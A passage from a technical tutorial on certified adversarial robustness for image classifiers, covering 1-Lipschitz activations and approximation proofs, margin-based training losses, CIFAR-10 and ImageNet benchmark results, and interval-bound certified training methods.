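Larger changes may alter the order, but they cannot grow either. Take two pairs, (a, b) and (c, d). If both are in the same order, sorting rearranges them in the same way and the distance between them stays the same. If a ≥ b but c < d, sorting swaps only the second pair. The squared distance then goes from (a − c)² + (b − d)² to (a − d)² + (b − c)², which is smaller by

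2(a − b)(d − c).

Neither factor is negative, so the distance cannot increase. For example, (3, 1) and (0, 2) have a squared distance of 10. Sorting turns the second pair into (2, 0), and the squared distance falls to 2.

A MinMax network with weight norms of 1 computes |x| exactly. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), and the activation sorts this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The output layer, with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2, then returns |x|.

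MinMax folds the plane along the line where its two inputs are equal. Householder activations generalise this to folds along any line through the origin. LipNeXt uses a simpler fold, β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. Hu and colleagues prove that β-Abs with β = 0.5 is the same as MinMax up to a rotation. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns (1, 3) into (−2, 4)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first coordinate gives (2, 4)/√2, and rotating back gives (3, 1), the sorted pair.

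Neumayer and colleagues instead learn a separate piecewise linear activation for each unit, with slopes between −1 and 1. They prove that with three pieces per activation, a norm-limited network can approximate at least as many functions as it could with any other 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each number separately. When the limit is on the spectral norm, these networks can also approximate every function that GroupSort networks can.

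### The lattice argument

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks are universal approximators of 1-Lipschitz functions with a single output, on any closed and bounded region. Their proof uses a lemma about families of 1-Lipschitz functions. A family can approximate all such functions if it meets two conditions:

- It is a lattice, which means that whenever it contains f and g, it also contains max(f, g) and min(f, g).
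- For any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the family takes those values there.

To see why this is enough, let h be the target function and fix a point x. For each other point y, choose a function from the family that agrees with h at both x and y, and so is close to h near y. The maximum of enough of these functions equals h at x and is nowhere far below h. Repeat this for many points x and take the minimum of the results. That minimum is nowhere far above h and still nowhere far below it.

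GroupSort networks meet both conditions. A single linear layer can match any two permitted values at two points. To get the maximum or minimum of two networks, the designer places them side by side, sorts their outputs and keeps the larger or smaller one.

The toy network has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so half of it is 1-Lipschitz, and it has a simple lattice form:

f(x)/2 = min(max(x, 0), 1.5 − x/2).

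Sorting x and 0 gives the maximum, and sorting the result with 1.5 − x/2 gives the minimum.

The theorem assumes that in every layer after the first, the absolute weights in each row add up to at most 1, which limits the matrix's ∞-norm to 1. For inputs measured in ℓ2, each row of the first layer must have an ℓ2 length of at most 1. Placing networks side by side keeps the weights within these limits but can raise the spectral norm. In the toy example, the first layer computes x, 0 and 1.5 − x/2, so its weights are 1, 0 and −½. Each row is within the limit, but the spectral norm is √1.25 ≈ 1.12. Anil and colleagues therefore left open whether the theorem also holds with spectral norms of at most 1, the usual constraint for ℓ2 certificates. They extended the theorem to several outputs only for the ℓ∞ norm.

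### ReLU networks can approximate the same functions

A residual connection is one way to make up for ReLU's lost slope. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied ReLU networks built from residual layers like CPL. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, the layer x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx) turns (x₁, x₂) into

(x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)),

which is the sorted pair. The lattice argument therefore applies, and these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output.

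This theorem puts no norm limit on the layer that feeds the input into the hidden units. Existing implementations do limit that layer's norm, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Murari and colleagues solved this problem with a modified design that constrains every layer and needs only d + 3 hidden units per layer for d inputs. For networks with several outputs, they proved only that the networks can come close to any 1-Lipschitz map, not that the networks themselves are 1-Lipschitz.

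*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, November 2026) proved that plain ReLU networks with spectral norms of at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz map in ℓ2, for any number of inputs and outputs. This settles universal approximation with several outputs, which Brau and colleagues had still described as an unknown case in October 2026. Goujon also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

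The theorem is consistent with the earlier result about |x|, since a network can come arbitrarily close to a function without equalling it. It refutes the statement in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* that universal approximation requires an activation that preserves gradient length, and it answers the question Anil and colleagues left open. Sorting the pair (x, 0) gives ReLU(x) as the larger entry, so a MinMax network can copy any ReLU network without raising its spectral norms.

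Goujon's proof has three steps.

1. **Reduce the problem to finitely many points.** Choose sample inputs so that every input in the region is within ε/3 of one of them. If a 1-Lipschitz network is within ε/3 of the target at each sample, it is within ε everywhere, because neither function can change by more than ε/3 on the way to the nearest sample.
2. **Move the samples gradually.** Place each sample xᵢ at (xᵢ, 0) in a larger space, where the goal is to move it to (0, yᵢ), with yᵢ its target output. The proof uses proximal maps, each of which moves a point v to the point u that minimises φ(u) + ½‖u − v‖² for some convex function φ. A single proximal map can't turn the difference between two samples by 90 degrees without shrinking it to zero. It can turn the difference by a small angle θ if it also shrinks it by a factor of cos θ. With J turns of 90°/J each, the total factor is cos(90°/J)ᴶ,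 which approaches 1 as J grows.
3. **Build each move from ReLU layers.** A sequence of projections onto half-spaces approximates each proximal map. To project onto a half-space, the network rotates the space until the boundary is perpendicular to one axis, caps that coordinate at some value c and rotates back. ReLU can do the capping, because min(t, c) = c − ReLU(c − t). The other coordinates pass through unchanged as ReLU(t + B) − B, where B is large enough to keep the unit on. Every part is 1-Lipschitz, so later layers don't amplify earlier errors.

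To compute |x| with projections, each input x starts at (x, 0) in a plane, so positive inputs lie on a ray pointing right and negative inputs on a ray pointing left. The first projection is onto the half-plane above a line through the origin that rises to the right at angle θ. It moves the right-hand ray onto the line and scales it by cos θ, but leaves the left-hand ray in place. A mirror-image projection then lifts the left-hand ray. Repeating both projections with steeper and steeper lines brings the two rays to the vertical axis, where each point has height cos(90°/J)ᴶ·|x|.

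Each projection uses one hidden layer. The slope is 0.88 with 20 hidden layers (J = 10) and 0.988 with 200. If all of a classifier's scores were multiplied by 0.88, every certified radius would shrink by 12%, a loss that a single MinMax layer avoids.

The proof needs rotations, which generally break an ∞-norm limit. For example, the absolute weights in each row of a 45-degree rotation sum to √2. Neumayer and colleagues had already proved that ReLU networks with ∞-norm limits are not universal. The total change in such a network's slope along a line stays below a fixed bound, however many layers it has. GroupSort is therefore the better choice for a designer who uses ∞-norm limits to get an ℓ∞ guarantee, because the theorem of Anil and colleagues holds for it.

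### Depth, training and measured differences

Goujon's theorem doesn't bound the depth or width needed for a given accuracy, and it doesn't show that gradient descent can find the right weights. The hand construction for |x| needs hundreds of layers to get within 1%, while MinMax computes |x| with one layer.

*Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for a different constraint, which limits a tighter version of the product of layer norms. The natural two-unit network for the inverted V shape ½ − |x − ½| has a product of 2, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. Applying the network m times in a row leaves the function unchanged between 0 and 1 but raises the product to 2ᵐ.

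The two units have exactly opposite inputs, so they are never on together. Shi and colleagues calculate each layer's norm only over sets of units that contain no opposite pair, which gives the correct bound of 1. With this refined product held fixed, they prove that fixed-width networks of depth D can approximate sufficiently smooth functions with an error of about D^(−s/d), where s measures smoothness and d is the number of inputs. The depth needed for a given accuracy therefore grows quickly with the number of inputs. The result doesn't apply to networks whose layers all have norms of at most 1, because the individual layers here can exceed that limit.

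In experiments, activations perform very differently when the task needs the maximum allowed slope everywhere. Anil and colleagues trained norm-limited networks on a task whose ideal solution is a cone, a function that rises with slope 1 in every direction from a central point. The best possible score is 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
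|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MinMax | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Depth helped ReLU only a little. Sorting the whole layer did best here. MinMax layers can reproduce a full sort in stages, and Anil and colleagues found that full sorting was often harder to train than MinMax. They also used 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate the distance between real and computer-generated MNIST images. Each estimate is a lower bound on the true distance, so higher is better. With orthogonalised weights, ReLU reached 1.40 and MinMax 2.16. With weights only divided by their spectral norm, ReLU reached 0.95 and MinMax 1.36, so both the activation and the weight constraint matter.

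The choice among activations that preserve gradient length makes little difference to certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues compared four such activations in the same LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10.

| Activation | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MinMax | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6% | 72.9% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% |

MinMax and β-Abs with β = 0.5 can represent the same functions, so the 0.2-point gap between them must come from training. The results span only 0.7 points, but β = 0.75 was also best at the two larger radii tested and on CIFAR-100, so it is a reasonable default for ℓ2 certificates. MinMax is a good alternative, and Anil and colleagues note that a dedicated implementation of it can run as efficiently as ReLU.

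## Training for large margins, and the accuracy reached

The layers and activations of a 1-Lipschitz network limit how fast its margins can change, but whether those margins are large depends on the loss used in training.

### Why certificates can be correct but tiny

The Lipschitz constraint is only an upper limit on the slope. Half the toy function, f/2, is 1-Lipschitz, and with a threshold of 0.5 it makes the same decisions as before. Its score at x = 4 is −0.5, which is 1 below the threshold, so the certified radius is 1. The function f/20 with a threshold of 0.05 is also 1-Lipschitz and makes the same decisions, but its certified radius at x = 4 is only 0.1. Both certificates are correct, and a loss that only counts wrong answers has the same value for both functions.

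The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, favours larger margins. It converts the scores to probabilities with softmax and takes minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. With two classes and a margin M, this equals log(1 + e^(−M)). Ordinary networks make the loss small by scaling up their scores. If a 1-Lipschitz network multiplies its scores by 100 before the softmax, a margin of 0.05 brings the loss down to 0.007. A larger margin would barely reduce the loss further, so training hardly increases the margin, and the certified radius stays at 0.035.

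Without the multiplication, the loss still falls as a margin grows, but at almost the same rate whatever the margin's size. The common radius of 36/255 needs a margin of 0.2. Slightly increasing a margin of 0.5, which is already more than enough, lowers the loss 84% as much as the same increase at 0.2.

If two images of different classes are a distance d apart, their certified radii can add up to at most d, so a larger radius for one may require a smaller radius for the other. Brau and colleagues describe the losses designed for these networks as ways to allocate a fixed margin budget.

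### Five losses on one example

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives a photograph of a cat the scores 1.0 for "cat", 0.9 for "dog" and 0.4 for "ship". The answer is right, but the margin of 0.1 certifies a radius of only 0.07, half of the required 36/255 (about 0.14).

The hinge loss is max(0, √2·ε − M), which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 here. Its gradient raises the cat score and lowers the dog score at equal rates until they are 0.2 apart, and then the gradient is zero. The ship score has no effect because it is already far enough below the cat score.

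Tsuzuku and colleagues used a smoother loss, and Prach and Lampert added a temperature to it. The resulting loss subtracts an offset m from the true class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature t, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. With m = 0.2, the cat score falls to 0.8, so the photograph counts as misclassified in the loss. A low temperature concentrates the correction on the closest rival class, and the loss becomes the hinge loss as t approaches zero. With a high temperature, the correction is spread over all rival classes and continues after the image is certified.

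GloRo adds an "abstain" class, whose score is the highest that any rival could reach relative to the predicted class within the radius. Here that is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which beats the cat's 1.0, so the network abstains. Training applies cross-entropy to all four scores. GloRo normally uses unconstrained layers and computes a Lipschitz bound during training. The abstain score increases with this bound, so reducing the loss also reduces the bound. (Researchers later found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference certifier.)

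The abstain class adds pressure only against the closest rival, which can change from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that early in training it changed for more than 30% of Tiny ImageNet's training images per epoch, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their loss, EMMA, therefore raises every rival's score by its own offset. The offset is the smaller of the true class's current lead over that rival and the lead that the radius requires, or zero if the rival is ahead. In the example, the dog score rises from 0.9 to 1.0, and the ship score rises by the full 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6. The dog's offset grows with the cat's lead over it, up to 0.2, so training with EMMA favors the right answer first and requires the full radius only later.

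An earlier method simply subtracted a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy, which rewards large margins without limit. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that this spends too much of a network's limited capacity on easy images. Their logit-annealing loss is

−T·(1 − p)^β·log p,

where p is the true class's probability after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all the scores by T. They use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With an offset of 2, even a lead of 2 counts only as a tie, so the loss rewards margins far beyond 0.2. The factor (1 − p)^β reduces the reward as the lead grows. Without this factor, a cat leading both rivals by 2 would still receive 70% of the upward push that it receives in the example. With it, the figure is 25%.

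The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the two rivals, measured by its derivative with respect to their scores.

| Loss | Cat, dog and ship scores used | Push on dog | Push on ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Hinge | 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 0.1 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.005 |
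| GloRo | 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 (abstain 1.1) | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| EMMA | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Logit annealing | −1.0, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.45 |

The measured differences between losses are modest. The same network certified 66.3% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255 when trained with EMMA, and 66.2% when trained with a version of GloRo's loss. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, EMMA raised certified accuracy from 37.3% to 37.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 57.8% to 54.2%.

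Logit annealing has worked better. On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues replaced an existing network's loss with the logit annealing loss, which raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6% and clean accuracy by half a percentage point. They chose the loss's three settings on a small CIFAR-100 network, so other tasks may need different values.

### Trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy

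A larger offset can make it worthwhile to get some images wrong. Suppose one cat image lies 0.1 from each of three dog images. If the network gets all four right, no dog can have a certified radius above 0.1, so none reaches 36/255. If it labels the cat "dog", it can certify all three dogs at that radius.

With the hinge loss and a required margin of 0.07, the network can meet the margin on all four images, which makes the loss zero. With a required margin of 0.2, the lowest possible total loss is 0.26 if the network misclassifies the cat and 0.38 if it classifies the cat correctly. Minimizing the loss would therefore produce three certificates but misclassify the cat. A higher temperature has a similar effect, because the loss keeps falling as the dogs' margins grow, even when they can grow only by reducing the cat's margin. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature improves certified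 accuracy at large radii but causes a larger drop in clean accuracy.

The same trade-off appears in full-size networks. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet once for each of two test radii, setting the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Clean accuracy was 57.0% for the network trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% for the one trained for radius 1. A designer should therefore choose the offset and temperature by certified accuracy at the required radius, measured on images used in neither training nor the final test.

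The loss of accuracy also depends on the data. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) adds a Lipschitz penalty to several classifiers. With an ordinary linear output layer, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 points on Imagenette, but did not lower it on MNIST. These networks have no certificates, so the figures measure only the accuracy lost by making a network less steep.

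### Recognising underfitting and robust overfitting

Certification is fast enough for a designer to plot certified accuracy on both training and test images after every epoch. If both accuracies are low and close together, the network is underfitting. A larger network, weaker data augmentation (random changes to the training images) or a smaller training radius may help. If certified accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images, the problem is robust overfitting, and the remedy is more data or stronger augmentation. Clean test accuracy can keep improving during robust overfitting, so a designer can't rely on it to detect the problem.

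Correcting either underfitting or robust overfitting can cause the other. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried a loss that required the full margin for every image throughout training. To avoid underfitting, they had to weaken the augmentation or shrink the training radius, which could lead to robust overfitting. EMMA's offsets partly avoid this trade-off by adapting to each image. Hu, Zou and colleagues also increased the training radius gradually, from a tenth of the test radius to twice the test radius by halfway through training.

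In 2023, underfitting seemed to be the main obstacle to higher certified accuracy. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) started from a network too limited to overfit CIFAR-10. Adding eight dense layers raised its certified accuracy from 70.0% to 73.4%. The 1-Lipschitz networks that Prach and Lampert tested did not have this limitation, so the obstacle depends on the network and its training.

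The latest networks are large enough to overfit CIFAR-10. When Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. When they scaled it further without extra data, clean accuracy kept rising and certified accuracy kept falling.

### Results on standard benchmarks

LipNeXt, from January 2026, is the newest image classifier in Brau and colleagues' October 2026 tutorial. Its results at a radius of 36/255 appear to be the best published for certificates that hold with certainty. The table compares LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with BRONet, the strongest earlier network. All the LipNeXt models used the EMMA loss.

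| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
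| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The best LipNeXt model is wrong or uncertified on 18% of test images at radius 36/255 and on 44% at 108/255. Among networks trained without generated images, two older ones still lead at 108/255. An AOL network certifies 49.0% and an SLL network 47.1%, but their clean accuracies are only 71.6% and 73.3%.

Some of the uncertified images may still be robust. Lai and colleagues tested a smaller BRONet against a standard suite of attacks. At a radius of 36/255, its certified accuracy was 69.9% and its accuracy under attack was 76.1%. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%. The gap widens with the radius, so certified accuracy becomes a less precise estimate of the true robust accuracy.

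Results on ImageNet are much lower. Each row below shows separate models for the two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean, certified at 36/255 | Clean, certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
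| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as a BRONet trained with generated images, but its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is only half a point higher. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at radius 1, where its certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's and its clean accuracy is more than twice as high.

Randomised smoothing can certify more images than a Lipschitz network. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 by Hu, Leino and colleagues, the best smoothed classifier certified 79.3% of images at radius 0.25, against 69.5% for their Lipschitz network. At radius 1, the figures were 39.8% and 35.1%. But smoothing can need 100,000 network evaluations per image, while Hu, Zou and colleagues ran certification on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in under a minute with a Lipschitz network.

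### Width, depth and the number of classes

Hu and colleagues tested how LipNeXt benefits from size by training it on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and measuring certified accuracy at radius 1. With 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy steadily from 22.9% to 30.0%. The widest model has 16 times as many parameters as the narrowest, so each doubling of parameters added a little under 2 points on average.

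Quadrupling the parameters of a network with 32 layers and 2,048 channels raised certified accuracy from 26.2% to 30.0% when the network was made wider, but only to 26.8% when it was made deeper. Among networks with a billion parameters, those with 32 layers did best, while those with 8 and 128 layers reached 28.6% and 28.9%. A designer with room for more parameters should therefore widen a 32-layer network before deepening it.

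Certified accuracy falls sharply as the number of classes grows. The billion-parameter network that certified 30.0% on 400 classes certified only 21.1% on all 1,000. Hu, Zou and colleagues saw the same effect in LiResNet at radius 1. Going from 100 classes to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained version by about 10 points, but lowered both the clean and certified accuracy of the robust version by about 30. One possible reason is that every pair of classes needs a gap of twice the radius between them. Merging classes that an application doesn't need to distinguish may therefore help more than using a larger network.

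### What extra and generated data add

Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 5 points with each doubling of the training set. Brau and colleagues point out that this gain is logarithmic. Each further 5 points therefore needs twice as much data as the last.

A designer can add generated images to the training data when real ones are scarce. Hu, Leino and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images, on the CIFAR-10 training set and used it to generate labelled images. A separate classifier scored how well each image matched its label, and they discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. They then varied the proportion of real to generated images in each training batch.

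| Real to generated | CIFAR-10, certified at 36/255 | CIFAR-100, certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

The filtering classifier was trained on 940 million outside images, so the method uses some external information. But filtering added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, so most of the gain must come from the generated images.

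Hu, Leino and colleagues think the generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. Real training sets contain outliers and images close to a class boundary, and a 1-Lipschitz network uses much of its capacity to fit them. Adding easy images reduces the share of these harder images. Training accuracy rises faster on generated images, which supports this explanation, but the results in the table could also come from simply having more data.

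A generated image seems to improve accuracy much less than a real one. The CIFAR-10 collection contains 4 million generated images, about 80 times the original training set, or more than six doublings. At 5 points per doubling, that many real images would add over 30 points, but the generated ones added 9. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and the gain per doubling may shrink in larger datasets. Still, collecting even a modest number of new labelled images may be a better use of effort than generating millions.

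Generated images help most at large radii. They raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 by 6.0 points at a radius of 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255.

More generated data and computing power are unlikely to close the remaining gap on their own. The evidence comes from adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best CIFAR-10 network. According to Brau and colleagues, if the trend fitted in that work holds, raising accuracy under attack from 74% to its plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

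## Training with interval bounds on a box of inputs

The networks in the last few sections are designed for ℓ2 changes. If each input coordinate may instead change by up to ε, the permitted inputs form a box, which is an ℓ∞ ball. For such inputs, the main alternative to Lipschitz layers is certified training, in which the designer leaves the layers unconstrained, computes bounds on the network's scores over the whole box, and trains the network to give the correct class the highest score even in the worst case that the bounds allow. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that a very simple kind of bound is enough to train large networks this way.

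### Pushing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives each number in the network a centre μ and a half-width r. An affine layer Wx + b changes them to

centre Wμ + b, half-width |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the half-width, because in the worst case every input moves in whichever direction raises the output. ReLU never decreases, so an interval from l to u becomes the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

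For the toy network on the box from 0.5 to 1.5, the steps are as follows.

1. The input has centre 1 and half-width 0.5.
2. The left unit receives 2x, with centre 2 and half-width 1, so its interval is [1, 3]. The right unit receives x − 1, with interval [−0.5, 0.5].
3. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and turns the second into [0, 0.5].
4. The output is the left unit minus three times the right unit. Its lower bound is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and its upper bound is 3 − 0 = 3.

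The true range is [1, 2]. The lower bound of −0.5 combines the left unit's value at x = 0.5 with the right unit's value at x = 1.5, and no single input produces both. IBP stores a separate interval for each unit, so it loses the information that both units depend on the same x.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this loss by dividing the width of the true range by the width of the IBP range. The ratio is 1 when IBP is exact, and here it is 1/3.5 = 0.29. The excess width builds up with depth. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that most affine layers, including convolutions, widened the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100.

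### The loss used in training

Gowal and colleagues compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the box. They give the true class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest, then apply cross-entropy to these scores. Adversarial training instead minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

The toy classifier answers "A" when f(x) is above 1. For the input x = 1 and a radius of 0.5, the score is 1 above the threshold at the input and equal to the threshold at the worst point of the box, but the IBP lower bound is 1.5 below it. The two-class loss log(1 + e^(−M)) is 0.31, 0.69 and 1.70 for these three margins. IBP training would reduce the last of these losses.

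Bounding the difference between two scores directly gives a tighter bound than bounding each score and subtracting. If one class scores h and another scores h − 1, with h between 0 and 2, the separate bounds allow the first class to be 1 behind, although it is always 1 ahead. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last affine layer.

Training on the full box from the start is unstable, so training begins with ε = 0 and the ordinary loss. The radius ε and the weight of the worst-case loss then increase slowly until the two losses have equal weight.

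### Why looser bounds can train better networks

IBP bounds are usually far too loose to certify an ordinary network, but training can change the weights so that the bounds become tighter. For example, the function

2 − ReLU(2 − 2x) − ReLU(x − 1)

equals the toy network for every x ≥ 0. On the same box, IBP gives it the range [0.5, 2], so the ratio of true width to IBP width rises from 0.29 to 0.67.

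Other methods compute tighter bounds for the same weights. CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, bounds each unit between two linear functions of x instead of two constants. On the toy's box, the left unit is exactly 2x and the right unit lies between 0 and 0.5x − 0.25. The output therefore lies between 0.5x + 0.75 and 2x, which gives the range [1, 3], where the lower bound is now exact.

Training with tighter bounds usually doesn't produce better networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bound at radius 0.3. IBP reached 86.8% certified accuracy, CROWN reached 70.2%, and another method, whose bounds are provably tighter than IBP's on every network, reached 83.7%. They also proved that the best possible weights for such a method certify at least as many inputs as the best possible weights for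 IBP, so gradient descent must be failing to find those weights.

Their explanation is that tighter bounds often change abruptly or erratically as the weights change. For example, CROWN's lower bound for a unit that may be on or off is zero if the unit's input extends at least as far below zero as above it, and the input itself otherwise. In the toy network, the right unit's input runs from −0.5 to 0.5, exactly where the rule switches. If training raises the unit's offset even slightly from −1, CROWN's upper bound on the output jumps from 3 to 2.5, while IBP's stays at 3. The gradient on one side of the jump carries no information about the loss on the other.

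Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps. With ordinary gradients on a small MNIST network at radius 0.1, IBP certified 91.2% and CROWN 90.0%. With smoothing, IBP fell to 87.0% and CROWN rose to 91.5%, which supports the explanation at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, ordinary IBP training still did better than smoothed CROWN training, at 25.7% against 22.2%. Computing CROWN bounds during training also takes too much computation for the standard seven-layer network.

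### Mixing intervals with adversarial examples

IBP overestimates the worst-case loss, so training on its bound makes the network flatter than necessary and lowers clean accuracy. Several newer methods therefore combine IBP with an adversarial attack.

SABR, from Müller and colleagues, applies IBP only to a small box around an adversarial example. Suppose an attack on the toy classifier moves x from 1 to 0.5, and the small box has a half-width of 0.1. SABR shifts the box's centre to 0.6 to keep the box inside the permitted region. On [0.5, 0.7], the right unit is off and IBP is exact, so the loss is 0.69, the true worst case. Müller and colleagues also proved that ReLU intervals shrink more than proportionally as the box shrinks when negative inputs are more common.

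TAPS, introduced in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023), applies IBP to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest. The attack searches the box of hidden values for the point that produces the worst output from the later layers. It tends to underestimate the worst case, which partly cancels IBP's overestimate. Training the first part requires a rule for passing the gradient from that point back to the edges of the box. Each edge receives the full gradient if the point lies on it, and progressively less as the point moves towards the middle. TAPS would not help the toy network, because only one affine layer follows the hidden units and an attack on that layer finds the same −0.5 as IBP.

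MTL-IBP simply averages two losses:

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that the key is being able to move smoothly between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss by adjusting one number. The table compares the losses on the toy classifier, where the true worst-case loss is 0.69 and the attack may go either way.

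| Loss | Attack ends at 0.5 | Attack ends at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| SABR, half-width 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| IBP | 1.70 | 1.70 |

SABR's estimate of the worst-case loss is the closest here, but De Palma and colleagues found that a closer estimate doesn't necessarily give a better network. The best α depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10, a typical α for MTL-IBP is 0.004 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at radius 8/255.

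### Proving the result with a different verifier

SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP can all underestimate the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The guarantee comes from a verifier that runs on the trained weights. The verifier doesn't need a smooth loss, so it can use much tighter bounds than those used in training.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) first tries to prove that the network is robust on each image with IBP and CROWN, or to disprove it with an attack. If neither succeeds, branch and bound runs for up to 600 seconds per image. It picks a ReLU unit that may be on or off, treats the two cases separately, and keeps splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time. In the toy network, one split at x = 1 gives the exact output range, because the output is 2x on the left, with range [1, 2],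 and 3 − x on the right, with range [1.5, 2].

Certified training is still necessary even with a strong verifier. De Palma also trained a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training alone at 2/255. It reached 88.2% clean accuracy and 73.3% accuracy under attack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy to a network that a verifier can handle. Both use distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network. The teacher here is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student.

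De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty on the distance between the two networks' features, the values that enter the last layer. The rest of its loss closely resembles MTL-IBP's but averages scores instead of losses. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the penalty raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the noise.

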